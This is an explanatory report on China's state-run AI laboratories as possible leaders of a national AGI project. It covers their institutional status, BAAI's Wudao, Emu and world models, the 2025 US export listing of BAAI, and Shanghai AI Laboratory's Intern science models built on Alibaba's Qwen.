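# China's state-run AI laboratories as possible vehicles for a national AGI project

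## What are China's state-run AI laboratories, and what would a national AGI project be?

China's state-run AI laboratories are research institutions that the central government or a local government founded and mainly funds, including some that are legally non-profits and call themselves private. Four are prominent in work on large AI models: Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou. They work alongside private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The laboratories could also lead a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human intellectual work, if the Chinese state ever wants one.

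The laboratories' importance is disputed. Around the end of 2024, the *Profile* of Shanghai AI Laboratory by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, said that large technology companies drive AI development in the United States, while state-backed laboratories are frontrunners in China. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. Since then, it has no longer been safe to assume that state laboratories lead Chinese AI.

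### The four laboratories

Three of the four are "new-type research institutions", a Chinese category for research bodies with more than one kind of backer and flexible hiring rules. Zhejiang Lab began as a joint venture between a provincial government, a university and a company.

| Laboratory | Founded | City | Government sponsor | Status | Main line of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab | 2017 | Hangzhou | Zhejiang province | Provincial | Intelligent computing, networks, big data |
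| BAAI | 2018 | Beijing | City of Beijing | New-type institution | Large models |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | 2018 | Shenzhen | Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen | New-type institution within the national laboratory system | Computing infrastructure, networks, cyber security |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Shanghai | City of Shanghai | New-type institution, probably also a national laboratory | Large models, robotics, trustworthy AI, AI for science |

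Zhejiang Lab opened on 6 September 2017. China Daily's *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab* (2017) lists its investors as the provincial government, Zhejiang University and the e-commerce group Alibaba. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, became the lab's director in July 2023. Yicai Global, a business news service, put the staff at 2,200 at the time. Wang's biography in Group on Earth Observations' *2026 GEO Symposium / GEO-21 Plenary*, the programme of a May 2026 meeting, still lists him as director.

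As of 2025, Peng Cheng's director was Gao Wen. MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* links him to plans for "city brain" systems, which manage urban life by computer. The US Commerce Department put the laboratory on its Entity List in January 2025, so exporters need a licence to send it American technology.

Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled Shanghai AI Laboratory at the city's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2020 (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). Zhou Bowen, previously a chief scientist at IBM and director of AI research at the retailer JD.com, has led the laboratory since July 2024. MERICS describes him as a proponent of AGI who also wants strong safeguards around it. *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) lists the five research fields in which the laboratory was hiring: large models,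 embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots), trustworthy AI, AI for science, and AI systems and data.

Two other state institutes come up often. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), easily confused with BAAI, was founded in 2020. The Beijing government and two national ministries back it, and its leader is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. The Institute of Automation is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation. It is a partner in the brain-inspired AI laboratory described in *State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology.

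Among China's private developers, DeepSeek has released R1 and other models that anyone can download. The e-commerce group Alibaba has a team that builds the Qwen models. Alibaba has also invested in Moonshot AI, a start-up known for its Kimi models.

### Rank and legal form

Chinese laboratories have a rank, which depends on the level of government that designated them, and separately a legal form, which determines how they hire, spend and own assets. Descriptions of the four laboratories often confuse the two.

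The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *The PRC State & Defense Laboratory System* ranks state-level laboratories first, followed by provincial and ministerial, municipal, and university laboratories. At the state level, national laboratories outrank key laboratories. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha (2023), in *Controlling the Innovation Chain*, counted 14 national laboratories, six national research centres of similar standing, and 533 state key laboratories. A national laboratory typically has hundreds or thousands of staff and works across disciplines, while a key laboratory has tens or hundreds and works in one. The names are easy to confuse because the government has been reorganising state key laboratories into "national key laboratories", which still rank below national laboratories.

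The central government directs national laboratories, but the host city usually shares the cost. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission, the city department in charge of research, provides matching funds for the national laboratories in Shanghai and lets them manage their own spending. In *新型举国体制下国家实验室建设路径研究*, a study of how to build national laboratories, Wu and Wu note that China began developing them in earnest only recently and is still working out how to plan, govern and evaluate them.

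*Researches on Construction System and Relevant Suggestions of Provincial Laboratories in China* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes provincial laboratories as built by provinces to serve national aims as well as their own. Some provinces treat provincial status as a step toward becoming a national laboratory. Shenzhen Bay Laboratory, a biomedical institute in Guangdong, says its purpose is to join a "reserve team" for the national laboratories.

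The new-type research institution has a different origin. Conlé (2024), in *Guangdong's New R&D Institutes*, traces the model to 1995, when Shenzhen, then a manufacturing city with little research of its own, agreed with Tsinghua University in Beijing to found an applied research institute. The national planning agency defines such institutions as independent legal entities with diverse ownership, market-oriented operation and flexible employment. They may register as private non-profits, public institutions or firms, though a government may still provide most of the funding for those registered as private. In Guangdong, even those registered as public institutions are outside the state staffing system and are not guaranteed state funding. Local governments steer them through jointly run laboratories, research centres and business incubators, which give them access to public resources.

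A laboratory can be both new-type and national, as Peng Cheng appears to be. MERICS calls it a new-type institution and treats it as part of the national laboratory system. IMR Media's *Peng Cheng Laboratory Cyber Range*, a trade-press account, also links it to a Guangdong provincial laboratory for cyberspace science. Peng Cheng Laboratory's *2021年南方科技大学-鹏城实验室联合培养博士研究生专项计划招生简章* (2021), a call for doctoral students, presents it as a base for the country's "strategic scientific and technological force" in networks and information. Chinese planners use that phrase for institutions of national importance.

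Zhejiang Lab has a clear provincial role. The Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou to build four major labs* (2020) records that the lab was assigned to found the Zhejiang Provincial Lab for Intelligent Science and Technology. BAAI, which describes itself as a non-profit, is one of the new-type institutions.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is likely a national laboratory, but the Shanghai commission's reports do not confirm it. *About Shanghai AI Laboratory*, on the recruitment site China University Jobs, describes it as a "national-level new-type research institute", which falls short of "national laboratory". LabIndex's *PJLab*, an unsigned web directory and so a weak source, calls it a national laboratory, gives its official name as Pujiang Laboratory, and lists Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and the AI company SenseTime as founding partners. The official evidence is indirect.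 The commission counted three national laboratories in the city at the end of 2022 without naming them. In a later report it credited the national laboratories with leading an alliance for "scientific intelligence", and GMT8 Press' *The establishment of the Shanghai Science and Technology Intelligence Alliance* (2025) reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory launched an alliance of nearly that name in September 2025.

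### AGI and a national project

English-language definitions of AGI usually use the human mind as the benchmark. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more literally as "general artificial intelligence". Hannas, Chang and colleagues argue in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) that the word order matters. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that the term refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human intelligence, match it, or exceed it in some areas.

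This makes it easy to read too much into Chinese policy documents. A city that announces support for 通用人工智能 may mean a machine that can replace a scientist, or it may mean a large language model with many uses. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, treats a series of such documents as proof that AGI is now a state goal. But one of them, a Shanghai notice from April 2025, lists robotics and scientific AI as branches of AGI, which fits the broader Chinese sense of the term at least as well as the American one.

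A national AGI project here means a single state-directed programme that pools money, computing power and researchers to build AGI in the demanding sense. Generous support for AI in general does not qualify. China has for years had a "megaproject" for next-generation AI, one of 16 long-term research programmes that Groenewegen-Lau and Laha put at about 50 billion yuan each. But they class the megaprojects as project funding, which can be spread over many institutions without putting any of them in charge.

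The "new national system" (新型举国体制), the leadership's formula for mobilising the whole country behind a technology, does not require a single project. In the Jamestown account, the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products at scale. Such an arrangement could have highly centralised aims and still leave several competing developers.

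### Technical terms

Intern-S1-Pro, a model for scientific work that Shanghai AI Laboratory released in February 2026, has about one trillion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its designers divided much of it into sub-networks, or "experts", of which only a few work on each piece of text. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) reports that the model has 512 experts and uses eight at a time, with about 22 billion parameters active, or about 2 per cent of the total. Such models generally choose experts afresh for each fragment of text, and an expert need not correspond to any human discipline, so the city's comparison of the experts to specialists from various fields is a loose one.

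The gap between total and active parameters has a large effect on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens. With 22 billion active parameters the rule gives about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If all one trillion parameters worked on every token, it would give 6 × 10²⁵, some 45 times as much. A headline figure of a trillion parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a model cost to train, and it is no proof that the model performs well. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its time, whatever its size.

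Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, usually the larger stage, the model learns from raw data, mostly by predicting the next token. In post-training, the developer shapes the model for particular uses, for example by training it on worked answers or rewarding correct solutions. Both stages use accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's Blackwell or Huawei's Ascend. American export controls have restricted China's supply of the most advanced accelerators since October 2022.

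An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the Chinese industry, uses this term instead of the more common "open source" because a developer can publish the parameters and keep the training data and methods private. Open weights complicate any comparison between laboratories and companies, because a laboratory can take a company's pre-trained model, do only the post-training, and release a strong system without showing that it could have built the base model itself.

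### What an anchor would need

An anchor is the institution that would lead a national AGI project, set its technical direction, and hold its main resources. It would need capable models, computing power, researchers, money, and authority over other developers.

The ability to build capable models comes first because an anchor laboratory has to judge technical choices that nobody has tried before. A laboratory well behind the frontier would be directing teams that know more than its own staff. The relevant evidence is general-purpose models that the laboratory has pre-trained itself, and a specialised system such as Intern-S1-Pro counts only partly.

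The anchor must have computing power available for its own training runs, and owning machines does not guarantee that. Peng Cheng's computing system, Cloud Brain, has helped Huawei and Baidu train language models. In 2021 Baidu worked with the laboratory on ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model with 260 billion parameters. This experience is useful, but supplying computing power to companies does not by itself make the laboratory a project leader.

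Staff totals are a rough measure of research strength. Zhejiang Lab's 2023 total of 2,200 covers employees of every kind, and the roughly 410 scientists MERICS counts in strategic fields at Peng Cheng include specialists in networks and aerospace. Few people have trained a frontier model, and an anchor would have to hire them away from companies or borrow them. The flexible employment rules of new-type institutions should help with this.

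A national AGI project would need enough steady funding to pay for repeated training runs, some of which fail. The laboratories now depend on city and provincial budgets. The best-known source of central government money is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, reportedly worth 60 billion yuan. It is a venture capital fund, which is suited to buying stakes in companies.

Authority over other developers is the hardest of the five to acquire, since a laboratory cannot build or buy it. An anchor would need the power to make companies share researchers, chips or unpublished methods, or at least to divide the work among them. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a little influence through research grants. In the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *关于发布 2025 年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), the city and the laboratory jointly invited Shanghai organisations to propose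 basic research on "general AI" models, with grants of 500,000 yuan per project. Topics included robots that teach themselves new skills. The laboratory cannot direct companies such as Alibaba, and only the central leadership could give it that power.

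## What has the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built, and why did Washington restrict exports to it?

BAAI was an early developer of large models, and its Wudao series drew worldwide attention in 2021 for its claimed record size. The academy has since turned to smaller models that companies can adapt, and to models that predict images, video and physical events as well as text. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on the Entity List, alleging that it had acquired or tried to acquire American technology in support of China's military. BAAI called the decision a mistake.

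### Wudao and the 1.75 trillion parameters

The Wudao project began in the autumn of 2020, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and BAAI's vice director of academics, led the project. BAAI presented Wudao 1.0 in March 2021, and Synced (2021), a technology news site, described it as China's first home-grown system on that scale. According to *Large Language Models for Chinese*, more than 100 scientists from universities and technology companies worked on its four models, and the language model Wen Yuan had 2.6 billion parameters.

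In June 2021, BAAI announced Wudao 2.0, which it said had 1.75 trillion parameters. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported this as a record, ahead of the 1.6 trillion of Google's Switch Transformer. Foreign coverage mostly compared the model with GPT-3. The Next Web's *China's 'Wu Dao' AI is 10X bigger than GPT-3* (2021) included a subheading cautioning that size isn't everything.

The comparison with GPT-3 is misleading because the two models use their parameters differently. GPT-3 is a dense model, which runs every token through all its parameters. Wudao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model. He, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *FastMoE*, explain how such a model works and present the software that BAAI credited for its record. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains a pool of experts and a small network called the gate. The gate scores every expert for the incoming token, and the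 layer runs only the *k* experts with the highest scores. It then adds up their outputs, weighting each by its score:

y = Σ sᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts,

where x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and sᵢ(x) is its score. A developer who doubles the number of experts nearly doubles the model's parameters. As long as k stays the same, the amount of calculation per token hardly changes.

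*GLM-130B*, a paper by Tang's research group, Tsinghua KEG, about a later model, describes how Wudao 2.0's designers extended a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters with 480 experts. As a rough estimate, if the experts were equal-sized versions of one part of the original model, each had about 3.6 billion parameters, and all tokens shared the remaining 1.2 billion. A token sent to one expert would then use about 4.8 billion parameters, and a token sent to two would use about 8.4 billion. GPT-3 used 175 billion for every token, between 20 and 37 times as many, so Wudao 2.0 was much the smaller model in calculation per token.

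Its quality is harder to judge. In an interview transcribed in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), Tang said his team had not compared the system with GPT-3 because they could not access OpenAI's model. He claimed that CogView, the project's image generator, clearly beat OpenAI's DALL-E on a standard set of captioned photographs, but the developers ran that test themselves. According to Tsinghua University, BAAI also claimed that one of the models, Wen Hui, came close to human performance in poetry.

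The published evidence for the training software was modest too. He and colleagues tested FastMoE on eight machines with one Nvidia V100 accelerator each. Quadrupling the accelerators from two to eight increased the speed 2.5 times, from 10 to 25 trillion operations per second. They also trained a language model with 96 experts per layer. In January 2022, Microsoft's *DeepSpeed-MoE* noted that results from large-scale training with FastMoE were still not available. The largest Wudao model ran on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer, with some code that would not work on ordinary machines, so outsiders could not easily have repeated the run.

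### Why Wudao did not last

BAAI published more than 20 smaller models from the project and let outsiders query them online. It did not offer the largest one this way, because running it was too expensive. Tang said partner companies took copies of it away on hard disks. He also described an association of more than 30 large Chinese companies that would build applications for millions of users, and a joint project with Alibaba to generate images. He gave no figures for how many people used the largest model.

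The team's next steps suggest that it had doubts about the mixture-of-experts design. In December 2021 Tang's group at Tsinghua decided to train a dense Chinese-English model with 130 billion parameters. One technical reason, according to Tsinghua KEG, was that mixture-of-experts models performed worse than dense models with the same number of parameters. The researchers admitted that they had badly underestimated how hard it was to train a dense model of this size. Hardware failed at random, training became unstable, and the project was delayed several times.

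The resulting model, GLM-130B, had less than a tenth of Wudao's headline parameter count but almost certainly took more computation to train. By July 2022 it had processed 400 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb in the previous section. Wudao 2.0, with 4.8 billion active parameters, would have needed nearly 11 trillion tokens to use as much. Tang put the whole Wudao data collection at 4.9 terabytes including images, which is less than half a byte for each of those tokens. GLM-130B's developers measured its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at 44.8 per cent, slightly above that of GPT-3, which was then two years old.

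Zhipu, a start-up, supplied the computing power for GLM-130B, Wudao's successor, and BAAI did not fund the project. The researchers wrote that no organisation was willing to sponsor such a large project and give the result away. In April 2022 Zhipu lent them 96 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 accelerators, and the main training run began the next month. Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026) reports that Tang and two colleagues from his Tsinghua group founded Zhipu in 2019. The company took part in Wudao 2.0 before it moved to the smaller GLM models. Tang still listed BAAI as one of his two affiliations on GLM-130B. Jiang's *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption* (2024) reports that other Wudao researchers also went on to run start-ups.

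In 2020 and 2021 BAAI brought scientists from several institutions together to work on one set of models and found them a supercomputer, as the anchor of a national project would have to do. It did not keep those scientists for the next round of models.

Research elsewhere also made the race for more parameters look less worthwhile. *Trends in China's LLMs*, from the British AI governance research centre GovAI, links the end of that race to Chinchilla, a 2022 model from Google's DeepMind. The Chinchilla results indicated that more training data could matter as much as a larger model. Tsinghua KEG applied this finding to its own GLM-130B and concluded that the model should have been trained on about 4 trillion tokens, ten times what it got.

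Before this shift, BAAI had pursued even larger models. GovAI credits it with BaGuaLu, a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters, and Tang spoke of one with 100 trillion. He said his team had not finished training the larger model and only wanted to prove that it could run one that size. Such a run tests the supercomputer and its software but does not produce a useful model.

Mixture-of-experts designs like Wudao's later became common, including at Shanghai AI Laboratory, but Wudao 2.0 had an extreme ratio of total to active parameters. On the estimate above, the ratio was between 200 and 365 to one, compared with about 45 to one for the laboratory's Intern-S1-Pro.

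### Smaller models for Chinese companies

BAAI took a very different approach in June 2023, when it released the Wudao 3.0 series at its annual conference. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* says the series included the Aquila language models. These were small dense models, which an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by the blog technology24foryou (2023) presents as an effort to make adoption easier for companies. Hejuan Zhao of TMTPost, a Chinese business news site, was less generous, saying in the same article that BAAI could ultimately make only smaller models, for other Chinese companies to use.

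BAAI explained its reasons in Wenhui Bao (2023), a Shanghai newspaper. It said Chinese companies lacked commercially licensed base models, which are pre-trained models that others can adapt. BAAI counted 39 open language models released abroad between January and May 2023, of which 16 allowed direct commercial use. It counted 11 released in China, of which only one, a dialogue model, allowed such use. BAAI argued that a good free base model would save many companies from each building their own.

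The second reason was political as well as technical. BAAI argued that a model gets its values largely from its pre-training text. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that contains little Chinese text. BAAI calculated that only 17 per cent of the sources for that Chinese text were in mainland China. For Aquila, it used Chinese text it had gathered since 2019, more than 99 per cent of it from domestic sites. These sites are registered with the government, which BAAI treated as a safeguard for the reliability of their content. A state-backed laboratory is well placed to offer companies a model built to fit Chinese rules, even if the model is far behind the most advanced ones.

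The technical claims for Aquila also came from BAAI itself. In the model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, BAAI describes a design based on GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA, with a new tokenizer for Chinese and English. It claims almost eight times the training efficiency of a common combination of software tools. BAAI also built a model for programming on top of the 7-billion-parameter Aquila and trained versions of it on both Nvidia and Chinese chips. It presented this work as a way to encourage chip development in China. Nearly two years later, it lost ordinary access to American suppliers.

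By March 2025, BAAI had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets, and it said its models had been downloaded more than 600 million times (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). Downloads are a poor measure of users because automated systems often fetch the same files repeatedly, but the figure suggests that BAAI's influence now comes more from supplying other developers than from competing with them.

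### Emu3: text, images and video as one sequence

BAAI's most distinctive research since Wudao concerns multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text. When it began this work, most such models took in images but were trained only to predict text. In *Emu* (2023), BAAI's researchers trained a model to predict the next element of a sequence, whether it was a piece of text or part of an image. They also trained it on videos, which supply long sequences of images interleaved with text.

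*Emu3* (2024) made this idea the whole method. First, a tokenizer divides an image or video clip into small pieces and replaces each with the closest entry from a fixed list of visual patterns. Every entry has a number, so a picture becomes a string of numbers, just as a sentence does. The researchers then put text and visual tokens into a single sequence and train one transformer, the standard type of network in language models, to predict each token from those before it. In its basic form, training minimises

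L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model assigned to it. The model pays a penalty whenever it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next, and it makes no difference to the formula whether that token is a word or a patch of sky.

Emu3 can therefore do jobs that used to need several models. It draws a picture by reading a written request and predicting visual tokens, which a decoder turns into pixels. It can also describe a picture by reading the visual tokens and predicting words. Most image generators of the time used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Many models that answered questions about images joined a language model to a separately trained vision system. Emu3 used neither method and learned from scratch.

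The researchers reported that Emu3 did better than SDXL, a diffusion model that generates images, and LLaVA-1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures. Both were well-known open models, and beating them with a single general model was a real achievement if the tests were sound, but it did not put Emu3 ahead of the best commercial systems of the day. The researchers also argued that their approach brings artificial general intelligence closer. The reported comparisons do not establish this, because they measured how well a model generates and describes images.

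The method is also slow. Emu3.5, which BAAI released in October 2025, needs 1,024 tokens for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, or one for each 16-by-16 square if the tokens form an even grid. A model that predicts one token at a time has to run 1,024 times to produce that image. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes discrete diffusion adaptation, which makes prediction up to 20 times faster with no loss of quality by the developers' own measurements. The paper lists a more compact tokenizer as future work.

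Emu3.5 was a much larger project than most of BAAI's recent work. The researchers trained it on more than 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for the better ones. They call it a world model, meaning that it predicts how a scene will change, for example after someone moves an object. They acknowledge that they had not yet fully evaluated its new abilities, such as telling a story in pictures or showing a user how to do a task step by step.

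### Wujie and the claims to be first

BAAI now groups this work under the name Wujie (悟界). Wudao (悟道) means roughly "awakening to the way", and the new name replaces "way" with "realm" or "world". United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, lists Emu3 under the Wujie name, along with two models that BAAI released on 12 June 2026, Physis-v0.1 and RoboBrain Orca.

Physis-v0.1 is a world model meant as a base for products such as robots, video generators, games and industrial systems. According to BAAI, its predictions should obey physical laws, link actions to their effects, stay consistent over long periods and carry over to new situations. RoboBrain Orca applies similar ideas to robots. It predicts the next physical state of a robot's surroundings, which the robot could use to choose a movement.

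BAAI called Physis the world's first general-purpose base model of this kind. In 2025 it had made a similar claim for what it called the first natively multimodal world model. Nvidia had released a family of "world foundation models" called Cosmos in January 2025, so Physis can be first only if "general-purpose" excludes Cosmos and other earlier systems. BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, argued more modestly that in world models, Chinese researchers have their own technical approach and start level with everyone else.

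Outside tests are needed to show whether Physis supports him. United Daily News reports BAAI's description of the model but no benchmark scores or independent evaluation. A useful test would show the model the start of many real events, such as a robot arm pushing a full cup, and compare its predictions with what happened. Harder cases would involve objects and actions unlike those in its training data. A realistic-looking video is weak evidence because a model can draw a convincing splash and still get the physics wrong.

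### The Entity List decision of 25 March 2025

On 25 March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, added BAAI to the Entity List. Its announcement, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), covered 80 organisations in all. BIS accused BAAI and 11 others of developing advanced AI, supercomputers or AI chips for Chinese users with close ties to the military industry. Six of those 11 were units of Inspur, a large server maker.

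The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), justifies the restrictions by accusing BAAI of acquiring and trying to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization", and of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". It does not identify any model, chip, purchase or military customer. The law requires "reasonable cause to believe" based on specific facts, but the bureau did not publish those facts.

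This makes the accusation hard to check. BAAI certainly developed large models, but its link to chip development is less clear. Tang had spoken of working with a chip company on new hardware for large models, and BAAI trained the Aquila programming model on Chinese chips. Neither activity is overtly military, though either could have military uses.

Washington added a second company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, to the list on the same grounds. The legal text describes the Inspur units as subsidiaries but does not describe this company as a subsidiary of BAAI. Both organisations have premises on the third floor of the same building on Zhongguancun East Road, in rooms B201D-1 and B201C-1, which suggests a close connection.

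The listing requires a licence to send BAAI any goods, software or technical information subject to American export regulations, but it does not forbid all dealings with it. The bureau will presume that it should refuse a licence, though an applicant can try to persuade it otherwise. It set a stricter "policy of denial" for the Inspur units. A "footnote 4" designation in BAAI's listing also extends the licence requirement to certain products made outside the United States with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan on American equipment can need a licence.

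The listing extended the licence requirement for exports to BAAI from the most advanced accelerators to ordinary American hardware and software that other Chinese laboratories could still buy without a licence. It does not stop BAAI from buying Chinese chips or Americans from downloading BAAI's models. Openly published research and software generally fall outside the regulations, so BAAI can still read foreign papers and study most open-weight models.

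Zhipu, another organisation from the Wudao project, went on the list before BAAI. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official gazette, published the listing of Zhipu and several related companies in January 2025.

### BAAI's answer

BAAI said it was shocked and demanded that Washington reverse the decision. In *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*, Chen quotes BAAI describing itself as a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution" that makes its results openly available. In the statement Cheng reported, BAAI compared AI to electricity as a resource for all humanity and pointed to its role in international discussions of AI safety.

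"Non-governmental" may accurately describe BAAI's legal form, even though the city of Beijing sponsors the academy, because new-type institutions can register as private non-profits. The label does not show who funds BAAI or who sets its priorities. Washington's case did not depend on BAAI's legal form, since the Entity List covers private companies and individuals as well as state bodies.

BAAI's argument about openness is better but inconclusive. Publishing a model makes it harder to hide what the model does, because anyone can inspect it. But armed forces can also download it, and a laboratory that publishes most of its work can still do some for the military in private. BAAI's answer did not directly address the alleged purchases and defence work.

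The listing has not stopped BAAI from building models. It released Emu3.5 seven months later, and Physis and RoboBrain Orca eight months after that. These releases are little help in judging how much the restrictions hurt BAAI, because it could have trained the models on accelerators it already owned, on Chinese chips or on partners' computers. Any harm would be in projects that it delayed or never started.

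The listing may also damage BAAI's role as a meeting place. Its 2023 conference brought Chinese researchers together with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and with Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists who warn about AI risks. The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, argued that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on those risks. Universities and companies may avoid a blacklisted host when they are unsure what their staff can share, even though attending a conference is not an export.

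In the week after the decision, BAAI urged the bureau to remove it from the list, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025). A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and in some cases the Treasury, can add an organisation by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

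## What does Shanghai AI Laboratory build?

Shanghai AI Laboratory's main products are the Intern models, whose Chinese name, Shusheng (书生), means "scholar". The laboratory released the language model InternLM in 2023, and since 2025 it has concentrated on models for scientific research. It based the science models Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro on a Qwen model that Alibaba gave away, instead of training them from scratch, and Intern-S2 is very probably based on a newer Qwen model. In October 2026 the laboratory announced that Intern-S2 had helped prove part of a mathematical conjecture from 1995.

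### From chat models to science

InternLM is a family of base and chat models in several languages. InternVL, a parallel series, handles images as well as text. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Hugging Face page, *Intern Large Models*, also lists models for mathematics, software for training and running large models, and the testing platform OpenCompass.

The laboratory changed direction with Intern-S1 in July 2025. *Intern-S1* (2025), the technical report, shows that leading open models had improved quickly on popular tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but their average on three chemistry and materials tests had not risen. The researchers blamed a lack of training data, since scientific text is rare on the web. They wanted a method that would work for many neglected fields without being tailored to each, and presented this as a step toward AGI.

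The researchers also gave a practical reason for building on existing open models, which was to make better use of their computing power and focus on science. Chinese companies were already giving away strong general models by then, so the laboratory would probably have gained little by spending its computing power on another one.

### Whose base model?

Nearly all of Intern-S1's 241 billion parameters started in an Alibaba model. The laboratory took Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters, and attached InternViT-6B, its own 6-billion-parameter network for reading images, which brought the active total to 28 billion. It then trained the combined model on trillions more tokens, a step known as continued pre-training.

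*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes how the laboratory made its next model by adding experts to Intern-S1, so the Qwen ancestry carries over. The evidence for Intern-S2 is partly indirect. The laboratory writes on the model card for a 35-billion-parameter preview, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, that it continued the pre-training of Qwen3.5. The main Intern-S2 model has 397 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, lists a Qwen3.5 model of the same size that uses Gated Delta Networks, a substitute for part of the usual transformer design that needs less computation. The technical report, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), mentions the same component in the laboratory's model. The shared size and design do not prove that the main model descends from Qwen3.5, but the smaller model's origin makes it very likely.

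| Model | Release | Total parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | July 2025 | 241 billion | Qwen3-235B and InternViT-6B |
| Intern-S1-Pro | February 2026 | About 1 trillion | Intern-S1 |
| Intern-S2-Preview (small version) | 2026 | 35 billion | Qwen3.5 |
| Intern-S2 | September 2026 | 397 billion | Very probably Qwen3.5 |

The laboratory's Hugging Face page also offers Atria Dawn, a model for research and engineering work. According to *Atria Dawn* (2026), it is built on a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad. The paper's contact addresses are at Fudan University, so the laboratory's role in the project is unclear.

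Shanghai AI Laboratory's researchers evidently know how to plan and run large training jobs. Intern-S1's main text stage was continued pre-training, but it still took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, roughly twice as much as all of GLM-130B's training. The run had no sudden jumps in its error. The researchers had predicted a final training loss of about 1.16, and the actual loss was between 1.17 and 1.18.

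The science models do not show that the laboratory can produce a frontier base model on its own. Alibaba chose the basic design, gathered the original data and paid for the first and probably largest part of the training. If Alibaba stopped publishing its best models, the laboratory could keep using the old ones, but to keep up it would have to find a new supplier or do much more pre-training itself. This dependence makes the laboratory a weaker candidate for the central role in a national project.

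### How molecules and measurements enter the model

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Scientific data often fits this system badly, so Intern-S1 processes different kinds of data in different ways. Pictures such as weather maps go through the image network, molecules and proteins go through a special tokenizer, and long series of measurements go through their own encoder.

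Chemists often write molecules as strings in a notation called SMILES, in which C1CCCC1 is a ring of five carbon atoms. Ordinary tokenizers are designed mainly for prose and split these strings inefficiently. They also give the letter C the same embedding whether it means carbon in a molecule, cytosine in a DNA sequence or the third option in a multiple-choice question. That embedding can then mostly reflect whichever meaning is most common in the training text.

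Intern-S1's "dynamic tokenizer" deals with this in three steps:

1. It finds the scientific strings in the input, using labels that the user adds or rules and chemistry software that recognise the notation.
2. It splits each string in a way that suits its type and gives the pieces their own embeddings, separate from those of ordinary text.
3. It joins everything into a single sequence, which the model reads in the usual way.

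The researchers reported that Intern-S1 fitted up to 70 per cent more characters of SMILES data into each token than Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and an open OpenAI model. At that rate, molecules that take another model 170 tokens take Intern-S1 about 100, which saves computation.

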